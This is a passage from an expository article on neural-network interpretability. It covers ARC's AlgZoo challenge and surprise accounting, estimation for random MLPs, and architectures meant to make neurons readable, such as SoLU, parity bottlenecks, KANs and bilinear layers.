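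Unrelated errors mostly cancel. Ten errors of +1 or −1 typically add up to about 3 in either direction, but a proof has to allow for a total of 10 unless it shows that they cancel. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up through a network's layers.

A weak guarantee therefore doesn't show that an explanation is wrong, although the bounds do carry some information about its quality. Among proofs of the same length, those for networks whose attention scores were closer to having a single direction gave better guarantees. But even for the strategy with the clearest trend, this closeness accounted for only 41% of the variation in the guarantees. The same ambiguity affects the proofs for networks that combine permutations.

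### Estimates in place of guarantees

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work on compact proofs, concluded that proofs are too strict for large networks. *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* compares the problem to estimating how many digits of π are zeros. Nobody can prove that a tenth of them are, but a tenth is the obvious guess if you know of no pattern. ARC wants to treat networks the same way, assuming there is no structure except what someone has pointed out, and revising the estimate when someone finds more. It tried this on the network that finds the largest of four numbers. It followed the proof that checks lists with up to three different numbers, but approximated the errors instead of assuming the worst. Its estimates were much closer to the true accuracy than the proven bounds were.

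In January 2026, ARC released *AlgZoo*, a collection of recurrent networks and transformers to practise explaining, with between 8 and 1,408 parameters and trained on four kinds of simple task. For ARC, explaining such a network means giving a mechanistic estimate of how well it performs, meaning one deduced from its weights. Running the network on random examples and counting the right answers also gives an estimate, but doesn't explain why the network performs that well. A mechanistic estimate can still be poor, such as an estimate of 10% accuracy based only on knowing that the network chooses between ten answers.

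One of ARC's two measures is the squared error of the estimate for a given amount of computing, compared with that of random sampling. Sampling is hard to beat. If a network is right 95.3% of the time, testing it on 1,000 random lists typically gives a figure within about 0.7 percentage points of that. For the largest network ARC has studied closely, such a test takes fewer than 3 million multiplications. An estimate for a single network might be right by luck, so the comparison has to be averaged over many networks, either with different training seeds or with random noise added to the weights.

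ARC conjectures that a mechanistic method can always do at least as well as sampling, given suitable advice about the network's structure. ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives the reasoning. Suppose a simple calculation suggests that a circuit outputs 1 half the time, but the true figure is 49%. A difference too large to be chance must have a cause. Perhaps two parts of the circuit use the same inputs, and someone can point this out and correct the calculation. Or perhaps only ten of the input bits matter, and the circuit happens to output 1 for 49% of their 1,024 combinations. Someone then only needs to point out which bits matter, because a computer can check all the combinations.

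### Counting surprise in bits

The other measure, surprise accounting, counts how surprising a network's behaviour still is to someone who has the explanation. An event with a chance of 1 in 2ᵏ has *k* bits of surprise, so a fair coin landing heads has one. The total also includes the surprise in the explanation itself, which grows whenever the explanation depends on a pattern that could easily have been absent.

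ARC illustrates the method with a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates that has eight inputs, each true or false. The circuit looks random, but it outputs "true" for all 256 combinations. Better explanations of this reduce the total:

| What the explanation points out | Bits in the explanation | Bits left over | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR, which outputs "true" for three of its four input combinations | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
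| Also, the NOT gates in the two halves of the circuit follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also, wherever one half has an AND, the other has an OR | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The full pattern makes one half the opposite of the other, so the last gate computes "A or not A", which is always true. A much better explanation is unlikely, because the circuit's designer chose one half at random and made the other its opposite.

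ARC calls an explanation of a trained network complete if its total surprise is no more than the number of bits of optimisation used to select the weights. By this standard, a table of memorised facts can be a complete explanation if no shorter explanation works.

### Two neurons and two numbers

ARC has spent the most time on recurrent networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list. These networks read one number at a time, starting with every neuron at zero. After the last number, a matrix turns the neurons' activations into one logit for each position.

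With a list of two numbers, the second-largest is simply the smaller. ARC built a network by hand that finds it with two neurons, A and B. At each step,

new A = ReLU(*x* − A + B) and new B = ReLU(−*x* + A − B),

where *x* is the number the network has just read. At the end, the logit for the first position is A − B and the logit for the second is B − A.

| List | After the first number | After the second number | Logits | Answer |
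|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1 | A = ReLU(3) = 3, B = ReLU(−3) = 0 | A = ReLU(1 − 3 + 0) = 0, B = ReLU(−1 + 3 − 0) = 2 | −2, 2 | Second position |
| 1, 3 | A = ReLU(1) = 1, B = ReLU(−1) = 0 | A = ReLU(3 − 1 + 0) = 2, B = ReLU(−3 + 1 − 0) = 0 | 2, −2 | First position |

Both answers are right, since 1 is the smaller number in each list. The network needs two neurons because a ReLU neuron can't output a negative number. A stores the first number if it is positive, and B stores its absolute value if it is negative, so A − B always equals the first number. After the second step, A − B is the second number minus the first, and its sign gives the answer. The method works for any two different numbers.

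The trained network of the same size has 10 parameters and gives the wrong answer on about one in 13,000 lists. After ARC rescaled its neurons, which doesn't change its behaviour, its weights had the same signs as those of the hand-built network but less tidy values.

Every list of two numbers is a point in a plane, and ReLU divides this plane into six wedges. Within each wedge, the difference between the logits is *a*₀*x*₀ − *a*₁*x*₁, where the two positive coefficients depend on the wedge. In four wedges, knowing which coefficient is larger is enough to show that the answer is right. The other two contain the line where the numbers are equal, so their coefficients have to match, and they do to within about one part in 2¹¹ (2,048).

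The small mismatch tilts the border between the two answers slightly away from the line where the numbers are equal. The points on the wrong side form two thin slivers, which together cover an angle of about 1/2,048 radians. ARC tests the networks on numbers drawn from a normal distribution, for which all directions in the plane are equally likely. The error rate should therefore be 1/(2π × 2,048), or about 1 in 12,900, which is very close to the measured rate. Estimating the error rate this precisely by sampling would require tens of thousands of lists.

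The explanation contains about 40 bits of surprise. Checking the signs of the ten weights and whether four of them are larger than 1 contributes 14 bits, and comparing coefficients in the four easier wedges adds another 4. The two matches add 11 bits each, because unrelated coefficients would agree this closely only about 1 time in 2,048. Hardly any surprise remains beyond these 40 bits. Training probably had to adjust the coefficients until they matched, so ARC considers 40 bits a plausible figure for the optimisation too, and says it understands the network fully.

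This method checks every wedge, which soon becomes impossible as lists get longer, because the number of pieces grows exponentially with the number of steps. The next network ARC analysed has four neurons and 32 parameters, takes lists of three numbers, and is right 98.5% of the time. ARC used approximate symmetries in the network's weights to reduce the number of checks, and the resulting estimates were roughly as efficient as sampling. ARC thinks it more or less fully understands this network, though it is less sure than with the smaller one. ARC also used what it had learned to build a version by hand that is 99.99% accurate.

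### Sixteen neurons and ten numbers

The network that ARC couldn't check piece by piece has 16 neurons and 432 parameters. It finds the second-largest of ten numbers 95.3% of the time. ARC instead looked for neurons with recognisable functions and found five by following the large weights.

The values of neurons 2 and 4 add up to the largest number so far. When the network reads a number *x*, neuron 2 becomes their previous sum, *s*, and neuron 4 becomes ReLU(*x* − *s*). Neuron 2 is therefore the largest number before the latest one, and neuron 4 is the amount by which the latest number exceeds it, or zero if it doesn't.

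Three more neurons use these values:

- Neuron 7 becomes ReLU(neuron 2 + neuron 4 − *x*), the distance from the latest number up to the largest so far.
- Neuron 6 becomes ReLU(neuron 2 − *x*), which is the same distance with the previous number left out.
- Neuron 1 becomes ReLU(neuron 2 + neuron 4 + neuron 6 − neuron 7 − *x*), which is the same distance with the number before that left out.

If we ignore the small deviations in the trained weights, the neurons take these values as the network reads 4, 7 and 2:

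| Number read | Neuron 2 | Neuron 4 | Neuron 7 | Neuron 6 | Neuron 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 7 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 5 |

In the last row, neuron 7 is 5 because the largest number, 7, is 5 more than the latest. Neuron 6 leaves out the 7, so it is 2, because the largest remaining number, 4, is 2 more than the latest. Neuron 1 leaves out the 4, which doesn't change the maximum. Leaving out a number lowers the maximum only if that number was the largest, and the new maximum is then the second-largest. ARC calls these leave-one-out maxima. Negative numbers count as zero in these maxima, but this matters little because at least two of ten random numbers are positive about 99% of the time.

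ARC built a network by hand that computes all ten leave-one-out maxima and is right 99% of the time, but it needs 22 neurons, while the trained network has only 16. ARC gives three reasons why its account of the trained network is incomplete. Most of the remaining 11 neurons have many substantial connections, so ARC couldn't isolate them as it had the first five. ARC also couldn't match most of the trained neurons to neurons in the hand-built network. And it ignored small deviations in the weights, which matter more for neurons with more complicated functions.

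Because of these gaps, ARC cannot deduce the 95.3% figure. The 11 neurons may be performing a non-modular computation, in which no neuron has a separate function. ARC has challenged other researchers to estimate this network's accuracy from its weights as efficiently as sampling does, and says it would consider success a major breakthrough.

### What readers found

Several readers took up the challenge in February 2026 and posted their progress in the comments on *AlgZoo*. One found a formula that explained 99.2% of the variance in the activations of four neurons (1, 6, 7 and 8), though only about 95% in some subsets. The formula uses the largest number so far, the second-largest so far and how long ago the largest appeared. The reader could only partly explain how the weights produce this behaviour and had not examined most of the other neurons.

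Another reader found that disabling almost any part of the network greatly reduced its accuracy, so the network does use the unexplained neurons. When this reader set every number except the largest two to zero, the accuracy rose to 100%, which suggests that the other eight numbers interfere and cause the network's mistakes. The network also seemed to encode its answer differently depending on which of the two came first. Much of the encoding looked like a spiral, with the activations rotating as the network reads more numbers and the final matrix converting the angle into a position.

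Jacob Hilton, ARC's vice-president of research, asked whether the reader could turn this into an estimate of the accuracy. The reader had only observed the correlations by running the network, and would need to deduce them from the weights instead. The reader then started to work out which neurons are active at each step. Once the active neurons are known, the rest of the calculation is linear and can be combined into one matrix. The approach is promising, but no one has yet used it to produce a competitive estimate. In a later comment, Hilton called the progress on these networks "fairly marginal" and said that the challenge was not much closer to a solution.

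### Beating sampling on random networks

ARC has had more success with MLPs that have many neurons per layer and random, untrained weights. The task in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) is to estimate the average output of one particular network over normally distributed inputs.

With one hidden layer, a short calculation gives the network's exact average output without running it. A neuron with weight vector *w* receives a normally distributed total with mean 0 and standard deviation ‖*w*‖, so its average after ReLU is ‖*w*‖/√(2π), or about 0.4‖*w*‖. Multiplying each neuron's average by its output weight and adding the results gives the network's average output.

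In deeper networks, the totals that later layers receive are no longer exactly normally distributed. Wu and colleagues therefore describe the activations at each layer by quantities called cumulants. The simplest cumulants are the neurons' average activations and the covariances between them, and the higher ones measure how far the activations depart from a normal distribution. The method calculates each layer's cumulants from those of the layer before. Tracking more cumulants takes more computation but gives a better estimate.

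For a fixed number of layers and small enough errors, the best version needs fewer operations than sampling by a factor proportional to the network's width. The proof assumes polynomial activation functions, but the method also worked with ReLU. In tests on networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it beat sampling at computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. Its advantage was larger for rare outputs, which seldom appear in samples.

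But the method gets worse as networks get deeper, and ARC started a public contest to find something better. Hilton reports that the best entries in a warm-up round, on networks with 8 hidden layers, combined ARC's method with small trained networks that used its results. The next phase used 32 layers, and the best entries tended to be variations of sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. AIcrowd, which runs the contest, made the networks wider and shallower for the following phase, partly to give methods like ARC's a better chance. Entries for that phase were due by 17 October 2026.

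These results support ARC's conjecture for wide, shallow networks but don't solve the AlgZoo problem. Random weights have no learned structure, so the assumption that errors are unrelated is nearly right. The 16-neuron network is small, trained and recurrent, and its weights work together in ways this assumption doesn't account for.

### Whether complete understanding is a sensible goal

ARC released AlgZoo during a dispute about the purpose of interpretability research. Supporters of ambitious interpretability want to explain networks completely, while those who favor pragmatic interpretability look for partial findings that help with a particular problem and measure progress by how much those findings help.

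Neel Nanda, who led the work on modular addition and now works at Google DeepMind, is a prominent supporter of the pragmatic view. In late 2025, he and his team said they had moved away from complete reverse engineering and towards problems where they could test whether their methods were useful. Earlier that year, Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott had gone further, arguing that mechanistic interpretability had achieved little after years of effort and that a large model may be too complex for any explanation short enough for a person to grasp. They recommended studying a model's high-level representations first rather than building up from its smallest parts.

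Results from sparse autoencoders give the critics some support. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* reports that different teams got different sets of features from the same model, and that using the features for jobs such as lie detection generally worked no better than simpler methods.

ARC thinks researchers have put too much effort into partly understanding huge models and too little into fully understanding slightly complicated ones. It argues that networks with a few hundred parameters should become easy to understand before researchers can hope to understand language models completely. Language models can also find the second-largest number in a list, so a complete explanation of a language model would have to cover this task too.

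Researchers may not need to understand the 432-parameter network before they can understand a language model, which has far more parameters and might use a tidier method. The hand-built network needed 22 neurons for the leave-one-out maxima, and training may have produced something harder to read because the trained network had only 16. Still, the failure to fully explain this network is evidence against any claim that complete understanding is close, because the network is tiny, its task is simple, and researchers can test it on as many lists as they like.

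ARC wants complete explanations mainly because some failures are too rare to find by testing. Suppose a model causes a catastrophe only if three independent things happen together, each with a chance of one in a million. The probability of a catastrophe is then 10⁻¹⁸, and measuring it would take about 10¹⁸ random tests. Someone who knows about the three conditions can measure each one separately with a few million tests and multiply the results. ARC hopes to use such knowledge to estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe, and then to train the model until the estimate is acceptably low. An incomplete explanation might miss one of the ways the catastrophe can happen.

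ARC doesn't expect anyone to grasp a complete explanation, so the objection that no person could doesn't affect this plan much. It imagines an explanation in a formal language, perhaps as long as the network and just as hard to read. An algorithm would use this explanation to calculate the estimate. ARC therefore calls its approach "ambitious" and "mechanistic" but perhaps not "interpretability". People would get reliable figures about a model, but they wouldn't understand it the way Nanda and colleagues came to understand how a transformer adds. ARC's goals are also partly pragmatic, since a method that estimated only some rare failures would already be useful.

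In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire published an essay claiming that networks are far more readable than most researchers believe. He had co-written *Zoom In*, but now argued that the field had misread its main evidence for polysemantic neurons. According to *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, in the Hindustan Times, he reinterpreted a neuron that responds to foxes' faces and the fronts of cars as a detector of pointed shapes. In 2023 he could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model. He now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning, and his preliminary figure for a newer model is about 90%. Zvi, in *I Can See Everything*, considers the work important but warns that the 1.7% and 90% figures aren't directly comparable.

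Nanda doubts that such findings can guarantee a complete picture, because a neuron that looks harmless might combine with others to do something dangerous. Correctly labeling each of the 16 neurons in the AlgZoo network would fall short of ARC's standard for the same reason. The labels would not explain why the network is right 95.3% of the time, because its accuracy depends on how the neurons' small errors combine.

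## Changing the activation function so that each neuron carries one meaning

If superposition makes a network's neurons hard to read, researchers can change the component that lets features share neurons and hope that the network works as well as before. In *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) compare themselves to reverse engineers who can also design the hardware the program runs on. They redesigned the activation function, the nonlinear function in a transformer's MLP layers.

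The usual activation functions, ReLU and the smoother GeLU, act on each neuron separately, so a feature can be spread over many neurons with little loss. With the new function, the softmax linear unit (SoLU), larger activations in a layer suppress smaller ones.

### Making neurons compete

GeLU multiplies each neuron's input *x* by a number between 0 and 1 that depends only on *x*. SoLU multiplies it by a number that depends on the whole layer:

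SoLU(*x*) = *x* × softmax(*x*), where softmax(*x*)ᵢ = exp(*x*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*x*ⱼ).

The softmax gives every neuron a share, and the shares add up to one. Larger inputs get far larger shares because of the exponential, which can reduce the outputs of neurons with small inputs to almost nothing. For the inputs 4, 1, 4 and 1, the shares are 0.476, 0.024, 0.476 and 0.024. Multiplying each input by its share gives outputs of about 1.9, 0.02, 1.9 and 0.02.

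The next example compares two features of equal strength in a layer of eight neurons. One feature has a neuron to itself and the other is spread over four:

| Input | After SoLU | After normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| One neuron at 4, seven at 0 | One at 3.55, seven at 0 | One at 2.65, seven at −0.38 |
| Four neurons at 2, four at 0 | Four at 0.44, four at 0 | Four at 1, four at −1 |

Both input vectors have length 4. SoLU shortens one to 3.55 and the other, whose feature is spread across several neurons, to 0.88. The spread-out feature loses most of its strength, which pushes training toward putting important features in neurons of their own.

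With SoLU alone, neurons became much easier to interpret, but the models performed only as well as ordinary models 30% to 50% smaller. Elhage and colleagues then added a normalisation step, LayerNorm, which subtracts the layer's mean activation and divides by the standard deviation. They hoped it would make training easier, and it restored the lost performance.

The last column of the table suggests a less welcome reason for the improvement. After normalisation both vectors have length 2.83, so the spread-out feature is as strong as the other one again. LayerNorm ignores the overall scale of its input, and the denominator of the softmax only changes the scale, so it cancels:

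LN(*x* × softmax(*x*)) = LN(*x* × exp(*x*)).

The denominator therefore affects only the activations before normalisation, which are the ones Elhage and colleagues tried to interpret. The exponential still affects the rest of the network, because it favours large activations over moderate ones.

### Ratings by people

Elhage and colleagues compared the two designs by training pairs of language models with 1 to 64 layers, the largest with about 50 billion parameters. Each SoLU model with normalisation performed like an ordinary model between 0.95 and 1.05 times its size. The SoLU models trained less than 1% slower.

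They then rated 60 random neurons from each of ten models, without knowing which design each neuron came from. For each neuron, a rater looked at about 20 text passages that activated it strongly, for one or two minutes in total. They counted the neuron as interpretable if a single rule, such as "any phrase relating to music", explained at least 80% of its strongest activations.

In the models with up to 40 layers, the share of interpretable neurons rose from about 35% to about 60%. In the 64-layer model, it rose only from 33% to 42%. Larger models may have subtler features that take more than two minutes to recognise, but Elhage and colleagues did not know whether this explained the smaller gain. A 16-layer model with the normalisation but without SoLU scored about halfway between the two designs, so SoLU does not account for all of the improvement.

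The new models let the researchers interpret neurons where they had failed before, especially in the first MLP layer. Three early neurons responded to the word "die", one in German, one in Dutch and one in Afrikaans. In a one-layer model, a neuron's effect on the logits follows directly from the weights, so the researchers could check their interpretation of a neuron that activates on base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. As they expected, the neuron raised the logits of random-looking strings and lowered those of English words.

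### Features that slipped through

Elhage and colleagues suspected that the normalisation was allowing superposition to return through small activations. One of them took a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right", especially for parts of the body, and sorted about a thousand examples by whether they fitted that description. Unrelated examples were much more common among the weaker activations after normalisation than before. The check was informal and not blinded, but the difference was large.

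Elhage and colleagues concluded that the models probably had two tiers of features. Some had neurons of their own and dominated whenever they were present. Others were spread over many neurons and had an effect only when no feature of the first kind was active, because LayerNorm then enlarged their small activations. These hidden features are arguably harder to study than they would be in an ordinary model, and someone who looked only at the activations before normalisation could miss them. They still considered SoLU an improvement because it let them understand more features.

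They also later lost confidence in the ratings. These were based only on the passages that activate a neuron most, which can hide its other meanings, as in the toy models of superposition. SoLU makes the ratings less reliable still, because it pushes a neuron's main feature into the large activations and leaves the rest in the small ones. The 60% is therefore the share of neurons with a recognisable main meaning, and the share with only one meaning may be much lower.

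### Two solutions with the same loss

In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) found a task that networks can do well without polysemantic neurons. The performance that SoLU lost without normalisation had suggested that networks need such neurons to work well.

The task has 512 invented features, each present in one input out of 64, so about eight are active at a time. A fixed random matrix compresses them into 64 numbers, and the network has to recover all 512 values using a layer of ReLU neurons, usually 1,024. The features overlap in the input, as in the toy models of superposition, but there are enough neurons for every feature to have its own.

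Jermyn and colleagues activated one feature at a time and divided each neuron's strongest response by the sum of its responses to all the features. They called a neuron monosemantic if the result was above 0.999. Networks trained with different learning rates (the size of each adjustment to the weights) reached the same loss but had very different numbers of monosemantic neurons. With the highest learning rate, 503 of the features had one monosemantic neuron each and five had two. With low learning rates, many neurons responded to a large share of the features.

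The monosemantic neurons had negative biases. As in the pentagon of five features, these suppress small readings that leak in from other features. Jermyn and colleagues therefore started training with all the biases near −1. No neuron activates at that value, so the network cannot learn until the biases change. They let weight decay shrink the biases towards zero until neurons began to respond, then switched it off for the second half of training. The networks reached highly monosemantic solutions at every learning rate tested, with about the same loss as before. Penalising the neurons' activations during training, a more common method, worked about as well.

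Jermyn and colleagues could also explain most of what these networks do. When a feature has one neuron, the neuron outputs nothing until the feature's value reaches about 0.4. Above that, the output rises in a straight line that stays slightly below the true value, to allow for the chance that the neuron's input comes partly from other features. If the feature has a second neuron, the line can bend again at about 0.8 and follow the true value more closely. About 65 polysemantic neurons remain, close to the number of input dimensions. Together they add a small amount to each output, roughly in proportion to the feature's value. The team could not work out the algorithm in the networks where most neurons were polysemantic, even though they had invented the features themselves.

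Wider layers had more monosemantic neurons. The negative start slightly raised the loss in networks with 256 to 512 neurons and slightly lowered it in networks with more than 512, the number of features. But every extra neuron requires more computation. When Jermyn and colleagues tried to reduce the computation by removing connections at random, the loss rose so much that a smaller, fully connected layer was a better use of the same amount of computation.

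The method has other limits. Monosemantic neurons became rarer as more features were active at once, and almost none were left when the average number of active features reached twice the number of input dimensions. On a harder task, which required absolute values, starting with negative biases wasn't enough, and the biases also had to decay slowly. Jermyn and colleagues tried SoLU too, but it behaved so differently that they dropped it.

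A language model may have far more features than neurons, so giving each feature its own neuron could take an enormously wide layer.

### Wide layers in which few features are active

Anthropic turned to extracting features from models after training. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026, first published in 2024) applies sparse autoencoders to the company's language model Claude 3 Sonnet. Other researchers kept trying to build the wide, sparse layer into the network itself. In 2023, Tamkin and colleagues introduced codebook features. At each layer, their network picks a few vectors from a large learned table, the codebook, and passes on only those. They reported interpretable features in models of up to 410 million parameters, but storing and searching such a table at every layer takes a lot of memory and computation.

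In *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*, Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026) avoid storing the table by calculating each feature's direction from its number. They write the number in binary, and each coordinate of the direction depends on a fixed selection of the digits. All coordinates have the same size, and a coordinate is positive if its selection contains an even number of ones and negative if it contains an odd number. Feature 5, for example, is 101 in binary. A coordinate that depends on the first and third digits is positive because both are ones, while one that depends on the first and second is negative because only the first is a one.

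If the selections are chosen well, any two directions are nearly at right angles, with a cosine similarity of at most about 0.04 in a residual stream of 2,048 dimensions. Training doesn't change the directions. Mack and colleagues assume that any such set will produce interpretable features, as long as only a few can be active at once, because the rest of the network learns to use them.

They placed one of these bottlenecks in front of every MLP layer. Each bottleneck scores a first group of features against the residual stream, keeps the strongest, and then scores only the features linked to those, which is much faster than scoring them all. The MLP layer receives only the sum of the chosen features' directions. The bottleneck also rescales its output, but unlike SoLU's normalisation, this rescaling can't bring back a feature it left out.

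Mack and colleagues trained models with about 200 million and 1.3 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens of text. Ordinary models of the same sizes reached nearly the same loss after 2.1 billion and 3 billion tokens, respectively. The new models also took 1.2 to 2.1 times as long to process each token. For the versions with two levels of search, training therefore takes about 14 times as long for the smaller model and 8 times as long for the larger. These increases are much smaller than the estimates for models with nearly all their weights at zero, but much larger than SoLU's 1%.

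The gain in interpretability depends on the measure. Mack and colleagues compared their features with those that two kinds of sparse autoencoder found in the ordinary models. On three language tasks whose circuits researchers had already studied, they could change the model's answer by editing fewer features than with the autoencoders. A general feature was also less likely to stay inactive when a more specialised one was active. But when a language model described each feature from examples and then used the description to predict where it would activate, the new features scored 0.80, below the autoencoders' 0.86 and 0.89.

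The bottleneck does not guarantee one meaning per feature either. The positive and negative activations of the same feature usually had unrelated meanings, so Mack and colleagues counted them as two features. The design also leaves attention and the inside of the MLP layer unchanged. Researchers can see which features enter the layer, but they still have to work out what the layer does with them.

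*Sparse Transformer* (October 2026) applies the restriction to the neurons themselves. It keeps only the strongest activations and sets the others to zero, which is a stricter form of SoLU's competition. For each of 100 random neurons, a language model wrote a description from the strongest examples, then used it to sort 20 new examples into active and inactive ones. It was right 86.6% of the time, a relative improvement of 43% over an ordinary model with the same loss. This implies that the ordinary model scored about 61%, where guessing would give 50%. The SoLU ratings were based only on a neuron's strongest activations, but the ten active examples in this test could include weaker ones, though the sampling favoured strong ones.

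### Learning a function for every connection

Kolmogorov-Arnold networks, or KANs, change the activation function more radically. In an MLP, each connection multiplies by a weight and each neuron applies the same fixed function. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *KAN*, instead give each connection a function of its own, which the network learns, and the nodes only add:

*y*ⱼ = Σᵢ φⱼᵢ(*x*ᵢ).

Each φ is mainly a spline, a smooth curve made of short pieces that training can adjust separately. A researcher can plot each curve to see what that connection does to its input.

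The name comes from a theorem by Kolmogorov and Arnold, which says that any continuous function of *n* variables on a bounded region can be written as

*f*(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ) = Σ Φ_q(Σ φ_qp(*x*ₚ)), with *q* from 1 to 2*n* + 1 and *p* from 1 to *n*.

In other words, functions of one variable and addition are enough. The theorem had seemed useless for machine learning because these one-variable functions can be too jagged to learn. Liu and colleagues allowed more layers than the theorem uses, and expected that smooth functions would then be enough for most problems in science.

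Their simplest demonstration is multiplication. They trained a network with five hidden nodes, penalised large functions so that unneeded ones would shrink, and removed the unimportant nodes. Two remained, and plots of their functions showed straight lines and parabolas. One node computes *x* + *y* and the other *x*² + *y*². The output node squares the first result and subtracts the second, which gives 2*xy*. For 3 and 4, this is 49 − 25 = 24, or twice 12. A network trained to divide positive numbers learned logarithms and an exponential, using *x*/*y* = exp(log *x* − log *y*).

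A network with one hidden node was enough to fit exp(sin(π*x*) + *y*²). A user can replace each learned curve with the formula it resembles, then continue training to fit the remaining constants. In this case, doing so recovered the original expression, with 3.14 for π. When no standard formula fits, as with the wavy Bessel functions used in physics, the user still has the learned curve.

These tasks suit KANs because each has a short formula built from functions of one variable, but the formula a trained KAN uses can still be hard to recognise. In relativity, two velocities *u* and *v* combine to (*u* + *v*)/(1 + *uv*), where 1 is the speed of light. Liu and colleagues needed five layers to build this by hand, but the trained network used two. It matched a known trick, tanh(artanh *u* + artanh *v*), which a reader who hadn't seen it before might not have recognised. The design also doesn't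 prevent polysemanticity. A node in a large KAN adds up functions of many inputs, so it can mix unrelated features as easily as an ordinary neuron can.

KANs are also slow. The original ones typically took ten times as long to train as MLPs, and the two were about equally accurate on a collection of physics formulas. *PowerMLP* (2024) counts 564 arithmetic operations for a KAN with 24 parameters and 36 for an MLP with 25. *KAN or MLP* (2024) compares the two at equal size and at equal computation. KANs did worse on images in both comparisons. On sound and text, they did better at equal size but not at equal computation.

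More recent comparisons differ on whether KANs are larger and slower to train than MLPs. In *Is the Statistical Advantage Worth the Cost?* (2026), which used 12 tabular datasets, KANs needed about 16 times as many parameters as MLPs and took over 30 seconds to train, while MLPs rarely took more than five. In *Kolmogorov Arnold networks (KAN) for aerodynamic prediction* (2026), the best MLP was slightly but consistently more accurate, but the best KAN was much smaller and trained faster. A KAN takes little compute only if a small one can do the task, and a person can read only a small one curve by curve.

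KANs are the only early design that researchers clearly still use, mostly to fit functions in science and engineering. *CAT Bond Pricing with Kolmogorov--Arnold Networks* (2026) uses them to price bonds that insure against catastrophes, and *SW-KAN* (2026) replaces the splines with a family of polynomials. In KAN 2.0, the original developers added nodes that multiply their inputs, so the network no longer has to build a product from squares.

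## Replacing the nonlinearity with multiplication: bilinear layers

A bilinear layer multiplies directly, whereas a ReLU network can only approximate a product and the first KANs had to build one from squares. Each neuron in the layer computes two weighted sums of the input and multiplies them, with no activation function. Researchers can therefore write down exactly what the layer does from its weights alone.

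### Why a ReLU layer has no short formula

Once we know which of a ReLU layer's neurons are on, a single matrix describes the layer. But which neurons are on changes with the input. Twenty neurons can have more than a million combinations of on and off, each with its own matrix, and most networks have hundreds or thousands of neurons per layer.

Sharkey (2023), in *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability*, writes the layer as

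ReLU(*Wx*) = *m*(*x*) ⊙ *Wx*,

where ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry and *m*(*x*) is a list of ones and zeros that switches neurons on and off. In general, the only way to find *m*(*x*) is to run the layer on *x*, which is circular if the aim is to explain what the layer does. The inputs' effects can't be separated either. In a neuron that computes ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂ − *x*₃), the effect of raising *x*₁ depends on *x*₂ and *x*₃ together.

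A bilinear layer replaces the switches with a second weighted sum:

*g*(*x*) = (*Vx*) ⊙ (*Wx*).

A neuron might compute (*x*₁ + *x*₂)(*x*₁ − *x*₃), which multiplies out to *x*₁² − *x*₁*x*₃ + *x*₁*x*₂ − *x*₂*x*₃. However many inputs there are, the result is a sum of terms with two factors each. Sharkey's main point is that researchers can study these terms one at a time and add up the results, which they can't do with a ReLU layer.

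### One matrix for each output

A neuron with weight vectors *w* and *v* outputs (*w* · *x*)(*v* · *x*), which equals *x*ᵀ(*wv*ᵀ)*x*. The entry in row *i* and column *j* of the matrix *wv*ᵀ is the weight on the product *x*ᵢ*x*ⱼ. Since *x*ᵢ*x*ⱼ and *x*ⱼ*x*ᵢ are equal, we can split their combined weight evenly between the two entries, which makes the matrix symmetric. A weighted sum of many neurons is also a quadratic form, *x*ᵀ*Qx*, where the interaction matrix *Q* is the same weighted sum of the neurons' matrices. In a network with one bilinear layer, a single matrix therefore describes how each logit depends on the input, even if thousands of neurons contribute to that logit.

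A symmetric matrix has eigenvectors at right angles to each other, directions that it only stretches or reverses. With eigenvectors *e*ᵢ of length one and eigenvalues λᵢ, the output is

*x*ᵀ*Qx* = Σᵢ λᵢ(*e*ᵢ · *x*)².

Each eigenvector is a pattern. The layer measures how strongly the input matches the pattern, squares the result, and uses it to raise or lower the output, depending on the sign of the eigenvalue.

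The product in the Clock algorithm shows how this works. Let the input be the four numbers cos(*wa*), sin(*wa*), cos(*wb*) and sin(*wb*). One neuron multiplies the two cosines, another multiplies the two sines, and the output weights 1 and −1 combine them into cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)). The interaction matrix is:

| | cos(*wa*) | sin(*wa*) | cos(*wb*) | sin(*wb*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cos(*wa*) | 0 | 0 | ½ | 0 |
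| sin(*wa*) | 0 | 0 | 0 | −½ |
| cos(*wb*) | ½ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| sin(*wb*) | 0 | −½ | 0 | 0 |

The matrix turns (1, 0, 1, 0) into (½, 0, ½, 0), so this is an eigenvector with eigenvalue ½. So is (0, 1, 0, −1). The eigenvectors with eigenvalue −½ are (1, 0, −1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 1). After rescaling all four to length one, the formula gives

cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = ¼[(cos *wa* + cos *wb*)² + (sin *wa* − sin *wb*)² − (cos *wa* − cos *wb*)² − (sin *wa* + sin *wb*)²].

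For 3 + 6 on a dial with seven marks, this is ¼(0.08 + 1.48 − 2.32 − 0.12) = −0.22, as before. Two neurons are the minimum because a single neuron's matrix has at most one positive and one negative eigenvalue.

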